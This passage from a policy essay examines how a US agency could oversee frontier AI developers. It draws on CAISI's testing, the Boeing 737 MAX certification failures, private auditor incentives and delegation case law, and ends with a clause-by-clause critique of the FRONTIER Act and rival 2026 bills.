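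CAISI has better access to models than one would expect from its budget. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that its staff can see what a model can do when unrestricted.

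This access depends on the developers' consent. A company that disliked a finding could refuse to provide its next model, which gives CAISI a reason to avoid offending developers. Access also varies across the government. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still could not use it.

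CAISI already gets some of its tests from industry. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A small agency can reasonably use a test that somebody else wrote if its staff can check whether it measures the right thing.

### Letting developers propose the safeguards

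An agency can use much more of developers' expertise if it regulates by principle. It sets an aim, each developer proposes a way to meet it, and the agency decides whether the proposal is good enough. For example, the agency might require that a model not substantially increase a novice's chance of making a pathogen. One developer might propose a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and another might propose removing the relevant biology from the training data. Officials would not have to invent either safeguard, but they could reject a weak plan, which California's officials cannot do under SB 53.

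British regulators use this approach for dangerous industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring each offshore operator to submit a "safety case," a structured argument that its installation was safe enough, which the regulator could accept or refuse. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends something similar for frontier AI, starting with broad principles under close supervision and writing more specific rules as people learn which safeguards work.

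The approach lets a developer replace an outdated safeguard without waiting for a new rule, and it draws on what the developer knows about its own model. But the agency's staff have to evaluate different plans instead of checking every developer against one list, so the agency needs better reviewers, though fewer people to devise safeguards.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles to supervise banks. After the bank Northern Rock needed a rescue in 2007, the authority's own review found that it had assigned too few people to supervise the bank and had not made full use of the information it had. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles." The understaffing may have mattered more than the bankers' lack of principles, since detailed rules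 also fail when nobody checks compliance.

Vague principles are also hard to enforce in American courts, because a company must have fair notice of what the law forbids before the government punishes it. An agency could fix this by making each developer's approved plan binding. If a developer promised to filter dangerous biology questions and then turned the filter off, the agency could penalize it for breaking a specific commitment.

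### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) borrows expertise more directly, by letting selected employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs and test results on its behalf. When they do this work, they are supposed to represent the FAA rather than their employer. Congress has allowed such delegation for decades because manufacturers have far more engineers than the FAA and know their aircraft better.

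Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this can go wrong. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

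By late 2016, the FAA had delegated nearly nine in ten of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did delegated work for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA's engineers concentrated on features they considered new or risky, and Boeing had presented MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, as a small change to an existing system.

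Important information then did not reach the people who needed it. In 2016, Boeing changed MCAS to work at low speeds and to move the aircraft's tail surface about four times as far. The inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but none reported it to the agency.

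Boeing selected these employees under arrangements meant to make certification more efficient, and they depended on the company for their careers. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. A law signed 24 days before the first crash had encouraged the FAA to delegate even more.

Congress kept the system but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each person who does delegated work and assign its own advisers to communicate with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command, and may face penalties if they do not. Supervisors may not interfere with the delegated work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating certain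 decisions about critical systems.

An AI agency could easily repeat the mistake made with MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. A developer might test a model, report that it poses little danger, and then give it new tools or more time to reason before releasing it. The report would accurately describe only the earlier version. A statute could require the developer to report any change that might affect a safety conclusion to everyone in the agency who relied on that conclusion. The agency would also need direct contact with the developer's testers, because a tester's manager may decide not to pass on a worrying result.

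Aviation had become extremely safe while the FAA relied on delegation, so the 737 MAX is not evidence that borrowing expertise usually fails. But an AI agency would have much less evidence for checking a developer's claims than the FAA had, since the FAA could compare Boeing's claims with a century of experience of how aircraft crash.

### Licensed private verifiers

A private verifier is an independent company that checks developers for the government. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, propose a particularly ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work in four steps:

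1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and suspends or revokes the license of any that perform badly.

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to be faster and more skilled than an agency. These regulators could pay what AI companies pay, and one that invented a cheaper or more accurate test would attract more customers. They could also replace an outdated test without notice-and-comment rulemaking. The government would then need to measure outcomes, which may be easier than writing technical requirements.

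For the most serious risks, supervising private verifiers may not be easier than regulating AI developers directly. The government can count road accidents and compare one private regulator's record with another's. But if a verifier approves ten models and none of them contributes to a pandemic, the verifier may have been careful or lucky. For rare catastrophes, the government would have to judge the verifier's methods, which takes the same expertise it needed from the verifier.

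California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have created a similar but voluntary scheme. Under an early version, the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes much the same bargain, in which developers accept private oversight in return for protection from some lawsuits. The federal FRONTIER Act also provides for licensed verifiers.

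A legal defense gives developers a reason to join, but it makes a lenient certificate more harmful. Without the certificate, someone injured by a model could ask a jury to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. If a careless verifier has certified the developer, the injured person may lose that opportunity, with little benefit to the public.

The main objection to private verifiers is that developers will shop for a lenient one. A verifier that fails a model may lose a customer to a competitor that would have passed it. The government can threaten to revoke a lenient verifier's license, but a simple calculation shows this threat may be weak.

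Suppose each developer is worth $10 million in future profits to its verifier and will leave if the verifier fails its model. If one of a verifier's five clients submits a dangerous model, the verifier keeps $40 million by failing it. If it passes the model, it keeps $50 million unless the government catches it and revokes its license, in which case it loses everything. Failing the model has the higher expected profit only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. With two clients, the chance must be above 50%. With one client, even certain detection only makes the two choices equally profitable, because the verifier loses its whole business either way.

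In the market that Hadfield and Clark propose, competition is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each additional verifier leaves the others with fewer clients and less to lose from a false approval. Heavy fines for false approvals would help. Taking the choice of verifier away from the developer would also help, since a verifier could then fail a model without losing the customer.

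### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Researchers have tested that last remedy on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state requires many industrial plants to get yearly pollution audits from private auditors, whom the plants traditionally chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator on a two-year randomized trial covering 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

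About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams revisited some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors could earn more by being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants also polluted less, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

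Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly on plants in the new system than on plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. An AI law that copied only the central fund might achieve much less. It is also harder to prove that an AI verifier was dishonest. Gujarat's inspectors could measure a chimney again and get a fairly definite answer, but two competent AI evaluators can disagree about whether a test was realistic.

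Studies of other industries also suggest that verifiers are more lenient when they depend on business from those they check. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging issuers in 1974, after which its ratings rose. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competition passed more vehicles, probably because drivers could easily go elsewhere.

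Neither of those studies was an experiment, but together with the Gujarat trial they make a strong case against letting AI developers choose their verifiers freely. The agency could assign each developer a verifier for a few years and pay the verifier from a fee on the whole industry. It might choose at random among verifiers qualified for the particular test, since a purely random choice could send a biology specialist to evaluate hacking.

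The agency would still have to repeat some of the verifiers' work. If five developers each released four models a year, checking a fifth of the verifiers' reports would mean four full evaluations a year. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it could probably manage this, though a thorough recheck might take much more effort than its typical evaluation. Private verifiers would then help a small expert staff cover more models, but the agency would still need that staff because nobody else could discover that a verifier's tests were poor.

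### How much power Congress can give a private verifier

Private verifiers raise a constitutional question that public agencies do not. Congress may give an agency considerable discretion, but courts have been much more suspicious of laws that let private parties regulate each other.

The main precedents concern the coal industry. A 1935 law allowed companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal, acting with representatives of most miners, to set maximum working hours for the entire industry, including companies that disagreed. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form," because it gave power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated.

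Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which made the final decision. Private parties may therefore help the government regulate as long as a public body keeps control.

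The Court applied this principle in *Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case about phone and internet subsidies. A private nonprofit company runs the program and estimates its costs each quarter, and the FCC uses those estimates to set what telecommunications companies pay. The challengers argued that the FCC simply accepted the company's numbers, which take effect if the FCC does not act within 14 days. The majority held that the company was only an adviser, because the FCC appoints its board, sets the rules it follows and can change its estimates. Justice Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately that she doubted there was any independent rule against private delegation.

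A verifier that only advises would therefore be legally safe. It could test a model and recommend blocking it, but the agency would make the decision. If the agency almost always agreed, a developer might call the process a rubber stamp, but a similar argument failed in *Consumers' Research*. The agency should still be able to explain its decision, if only because a court will ask for its reasons.

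A verifier that certifies models would probably be acceptable too, if the agency set the standard and could reverse any of the verifier's decisions. The timing of the agency's review matters. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the expulsion. The firm would have gone out of business while it waited. A developer that could not release a model for six months might make a similar argument. Congress could let a verifier's refusal block a release only after the agency confirmed it, or only for a few days while the agency decided. A certificate granted too easily raises less of a constitutional problem because it does not coerce the developer, but the agency would need to review approvals as well as refusals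 to protect the public.

Letting a private verifier set the standard would carry the most legal risk. If every developer had to obey whatever tests a private body chose, and no public official could change them, the law would closely resemble the one in *Carter Coal*. The problem would be worse if the body's board included rival developers. In horse racing, Congress let a private authority write national safety rules and allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to reject them only if they conflicted with the statute. A federal appeals court struck this down in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules, and in 2024 the same court upheld the rulemaking arrangement but objected to the authority's enforcement powers.

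Hadfield and Clark's proposal falls between certification and private rulemaking. Its defenders could say that the government sets the outcomes, licenses the private regulators and can remove them, and that a developer can switch regulators if it dislikes one's requirements. But the power to revoke a license doesn't include the power to correct a particular requirement, so Congress would be wise to provide both. A voluntary scheme like SB 813 is easier to defend because a developer can decline to take part and remain open to lawsuits.

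Agency control removes some of the speed that makes private verifiers attractive. If the agency had to use notice-and-comment rulemaking for every new test a verifier proposed, developers might wait as long as they would for an ordinary rule. Securities law offers a faster procedure. The private body that oversees stockbrokers proposes its own rules, and the SEC normally has 45 days after publishing a proposal to decide on it, though it can take longer. Some routine changes take effect as soon as the body files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI statute could likewise let small corrections to a verifier's tests take effect immediately and require a short public review for any change that would alter which models pass.

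## The FRONTIER Act tested clause by clause

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department binding power over frontier models. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, helped write it.

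No committee appears to have voted on the bill. Another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to take it up in September, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Targeted News Service reported that on November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow. The July text is still the version formally before the House.

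### Whom the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
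| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register, and report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

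The auditor would check whether a developer followed its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. The Secretary of Commerce would have the strongest power, the power to suspend a model.

Under the Act, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. With this test, Congress would make a value choice that California's SB 53 leaves open, which is probably enough guidance to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. But the test leaves officials a lot of room, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe well. Suppose a model offers $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, which makes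 the expected loss $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, which makes it $100 billion.

### Three rules in 180 days

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue "regulations establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks." Two other rules have the same deadline, one on licensing verifiers and one on which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. All three require notice and comment.

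These are express delegations, so they start from a strong position in court. The rule on changes is especially useful because it lets the agency decide when a modified model needs a new report, which a court might otherwise decide.

The rule on frameworks has two weaknesses. First, "minimum requirements" could mean the topics a framework must discuss or the level of safety it must achieve. Second, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a developer would cite that word if the Under Secretary prescribed a particular biology test.

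The summary also says that frameworks must conform to the Under Secretary's requirements. But the section of the bill that requires a framework never mentions those requirements, and its penalties apply only to violations of "this section." A court would probably read the two sections together, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

The deadline would leave only five days to appoint an Under Secretary, hire staff, write the rule and answer the comments, assuming a typical 115-day White House review and a 60-day comment period. With so little time, the office would probably copy much of its rule from the developers' existing frameworks, even if nobody lobbied for this.

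If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, large developers would still have to publish frameworks a year after enactment, but they would choose their own danger thresholds, as they do under SB 53. A President who opposed regulation could get this result by letting the office do nothing, at least until a lawsuit forced it to issue a rule.

### Who appoints the Under Secretary

The bill creates the office in one line of its definitions, which says the Under Secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary." Commerce's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation.

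This raises a question under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The President must appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint inferior officers. Under *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Under Secretary counts as an inferior officer only if the Secretary, a Senate-confirmed official, directs and supervises the work at some level.

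Two later cases show what supervision requires. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the final decisions of patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the appointment of health experts whose recommendations bind insurers, because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could dismiss them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect.

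The FRONTIER Act puts no limit on dismissing the Under Secretary, so the office looks more like the one in *Braidwood*. But the bill gives the rulemaking power directly to the Under Secretary and does not mention review by the Secretary. A developer could use this to challenge every rule the office issued. Congress could prevent the challenge by adding that the Under Secretary acts "subject to the direction and supervision of the Secretary."

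Senate confirmation would also solve the problem, and it would give the Senate a say over one of the most important AI regulators in the world. But the 180-day deadlines could expire before the Senate voted.

The bill also authorizes no spending for the office and no special pay for experts, and the fees it imposes on large developers cover only the cost of registration. By contrast, the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, so the new office would not automatically get CAISI's evaluators or its agreements with developers.

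Critics therefore expect the office to be unprepared and underpowered. Congress could still fund it through annual appropriations, but an Under Secretary with no staff would have to rely on developers and verifiers for almost everything.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but may not lower them. This is reasonable for revenue and spending, because inflation would otherwise bring smaller companies under the law, but it is a mistake for compute, because better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to build a dangerous model.

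The clause also conflicts with its own criteria. It requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that the law covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. The office must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish its conclusion about whether to raise them. But if it concluded that the right threshold was now 3 × 10^25 operations, lower than the current one, it could not adopt that number. A court would readily read the word "increase" to rule out a reduction, so only Congress could fix the gap.

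In the delegation model's terms, this limits how strict the agency can be but not how lax. It protects small developers from an overzealous Under Secretary, but a President who opposed the law could have the threshold raised to 10^28 and exempt most of the industry. The criteria would give a judge grounds to strike down such a rule if someone with enough of a stake sued. Developers would also always have a reason to lobby for increases, and the agency could not lower the threshold even if safety groups asked it to.

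A higher threshold would also narrow the emergency power, because the Secretary can generally suspend only a "frontier model." The Secretary could not suspend a model below the threshold, however dangerous, unless it was derived from one the Secretary had already suspended. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are already below the threshold.

### Verifiers who can only advise

Each very large developer "shall retain" a verifier that the Under Secretary has licensed. Applicants for a license must submit a plan describing their tests and how they will keep those tests current. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, and must revoke a license if, for example, the verifier's methods become obsolete.

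Supporters see this as the bill's answer to the speed problem. In *What They're Saying*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says verifiers make the framework "adaptive in a way static rules never could." His claim is plausible unless a verifier's license requires approval for each change to its tests.

The arrangement is also fairly safe from the constitutional objection to private lawmaking, because a verifier cannot block a model. The verifier recommends corrections and sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is adequate.

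But the developer does not have to make the corrections. The duties that carry penalties concern hiring the verifier, giving it access, and publishing or submitting reports. A developer that responded to a damning report only by disagreeing with it would seem to have complied. The Under Secretary might be able to require corrections by rule, because the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action," but that phrase does not identify who must act. Short of an emergency order, the bill gives officials no clear power to make a developer fix a problem.

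The bigger risk is that verifiers will be too lenient. "Retain" most naturally means that the developer chooses and pays its verifier, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The Under Secretary could write rules on conflicts of interest, but a court might strike down a rule that assigned verifiers at random as inconsistent with the word "retain."

Verifiers would also face few penalties for a careless approval. The bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and it sets no fine for a verifier that misleads the government. The main penalty they risk is losing their license. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, which is a useful safeguard, but an office without evaluators would struggle to know when one was needed.

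A President could also prevent verification from starting. The duty to retain a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that can take on a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, no developer would ever have to retain one.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce may issue an order "suspending or restricting a frontier developer's development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This wording should easily satisfy the major questions doctrine. Unlike the 2024 Senate bill, it also covers a model that only the developer's employees use.

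An order could proceed as follows if the developer asked for a hearing on the last possible day:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary must decide the outcome of the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
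| About 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

This is fast enough for a real emergency. But the provisional order lapses only about five days after the hearing deadline. If the Secretary decided a week late, the Secretary could no longer issue a final order, and could issue another provisional order only if the facts were materially different. A poorly staffed department might lose a justified order this way.

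A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final order, except on constitutional grounds. It can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which applies arbitrary-and-capricious review. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could ever review the evidence for the provisional order.

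A President could therefore have a critic's model taken off the market for up to 45 days without defending the decision in court. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, but could issue the provisional order without the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would also have to notify Congress within three days, but would not have to publish the order.

The bill makes these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. So a President could not use an older emergency law to avoid making the required findings.

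Industry would find it easier to prevent an order than to overturn one. A verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary may ignore the referral and does not have to explain why.

The technical evidence is optional as well. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding," so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by never publishing such methods.

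### Redrafting "imminent"

The definition behind the emergency power is one of the weakest clauses in the bill:

> The term "imminent catastrophic risk" means a present or impending catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is itself a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. "Present" therefore describes the risk, not the harm. A model that has had a small but material chance of helping an attacker for the past two years presents that risk today, so the Secretary could call it imminent. A court might insist that "imminent" means something more, but a provisional order would already have taken effect. A better definition would be:

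> "Imminent catastrophic risk" means that, during the next 90 days, leaving the model unrestricted would (A) substantially increase the likelihood of a harm described in paragraph (6) in that time, or (B) allow an irreversible step, such as publishing the model's weights, that would substantially increase the likelihood of such a harm later.

Paragraph (6) of the bill defines catastrophic risk. Part (B) matters because an attack using a model might come a year after its developer publishes the weights.

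| Test | What the new wording improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | A judge can check for a substantial increase in danger and a 90-day period | Courts still cannot review the evidence for a provisional order on its own |
| Presidential control | The Secretary cannot suspend a disfavored model over a small, long-standing risk | The President can fire a Secretary who refuses to issue an order |
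| Capture | Outsiders can compare a refusal to act with a clear standard | The Secretary can still do nothing, in secret |
| Speed | Officials can act before a release of weights, even if the harm is distant | Showing a substantial increase takes longer than showing a present risk |
| Expertise | Officials must compare the danger with and without an order | The Secretary can still overrule the experts |

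"Substantially" remains open to argument, but it is hard to replace except with a number that nobody could measure. The redraft would also leave the President freer to use other laws against slower dangers, because it narrows the definition of imminent catastrophic risks, and the clause on exclusive means applies only to those risks. Congress would have to decide whether it wanted that.

### Penalties and the right to a jury

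A developer that breaks the transparency or verification rules faces a civil penalty of "not more than $1,000,000 per violation," and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 22% of average yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion over three years. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Failing to register costs only $10,000 a day.

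The Attorney General has to sue for these penalties in court; the Under Secretary cannot impose them. This avoids a problem that many older statutes have had since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of fraud, tried the case before its own administrative judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitled Jarkesy to a jury trial in federal court, because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled an ordinary claim of fraud.

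It is less clear how far *Jarkesy* extends. In 1977, the Court let an agency impose fines under a workplace safety law whose duties were unlike those in traditional lawsuits, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. AI reporting duties also differ from the traditional ones, so Congress might be able to let an agency impose fines for breaking them.

In 2025, federal appeals courts disagreed about penalties that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on phone companies for mishandling customers' location data. One court threw out AT&T's $57 million penalty. Others upheld the penalties against Verizon and T-Mobile, partly because a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute. The FRONTIER Act does not depend on the Court's ruling, because a developer can ask for a jury before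 it owes anything. Under a 1987 precedent, the jury decides whether the developer broke the law, and the judge can set the amount of the penalty.

Imposing a penalty through a court takes longer than through an agency, and jurors may find it hard to judge whether a description of a biology test was misleading. The bill lists no factors for setting the size of a penalty, so early penalties would be hard to predict.

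The decision whether to sue also belongs to the US Attorney General, whom the President can fire, rather than to the AI office. As a check, state attorneys general who opt in to receive developers' reports may sue too. But if the US Attorney General files a case over the same violations, the state's case has to wait. An administration friendly to developers could file first and settle on lenient terms, so this check works best when the US Attorney General doesn't sue.

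### The dispute over state laws

The July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. The sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

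The text may not achieve this. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new," since they took effect before the federal law. Developers would answer that "enforce" makes little sense unless Congress also meant existing laws. A court would have to choose the best reading, and until then developers might not know which law to follow.

Obernolte defends preemption by arguing that developers need "clear rules of the road" instead of a patchwork. A single standard would spare them from reporting the same incident to several governments under different deadlines.

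The strongest objection is that preemption would begin on enactment, while the federal incident reporting system is not due for 180 days, frameworks and audits are not due for a year, and verification would start even later. If the bill displaced SB 53 immediately, developers could go for months without a legal duty to report a serious incident to a safety regulator. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill overall, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review. It also objects that the bill dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job after reporting a danger to the Under Secretary.

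Other critics reject any preemption of stronger state laws. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). They also wanted the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards.

### What changed between June and December

The sponsors' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), relied on CAISI, which would have developed voluntary standards under a director chosen by the Secretary, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The draft's preemption would have expired after three years, Roll Call reported. The July bill preempts fewer kinds of law, but permanently.

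| Version | Who would run it | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | CAISI director appointed by the Secretary | Suspended for three years if they regulate model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary | Displaced in three areas, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November revision | Senate-confirmed head | Allowed |
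| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Allowed |

Trahan's revision would fix several of the July bill's problems. Senate confirmation would end most of the doubt about the Appointments Clause. The revision also adds corrective orders, which could provide a step between a verifier's advice and a suspension, depending on how the full text defines them. Letting states set a higher standard would prevent most of the gap in protection while the federal office got started, but developers would lose the uniform rules that Obernolte promised them.

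Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would allow civil penalties and emergency action to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

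By December 4, the outline had become a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that neither bill nor the revised FRONTIER Act preempts stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

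Industry has pushed in the other direction. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Circulating a draft is lobbying rather than regulatory capture, and Trahan's revision a month later mostly made the FRONTIER Act stricter. The text could still change a great deal, because any bill that reaches the President will probably need votes from members who want uniform national rules.
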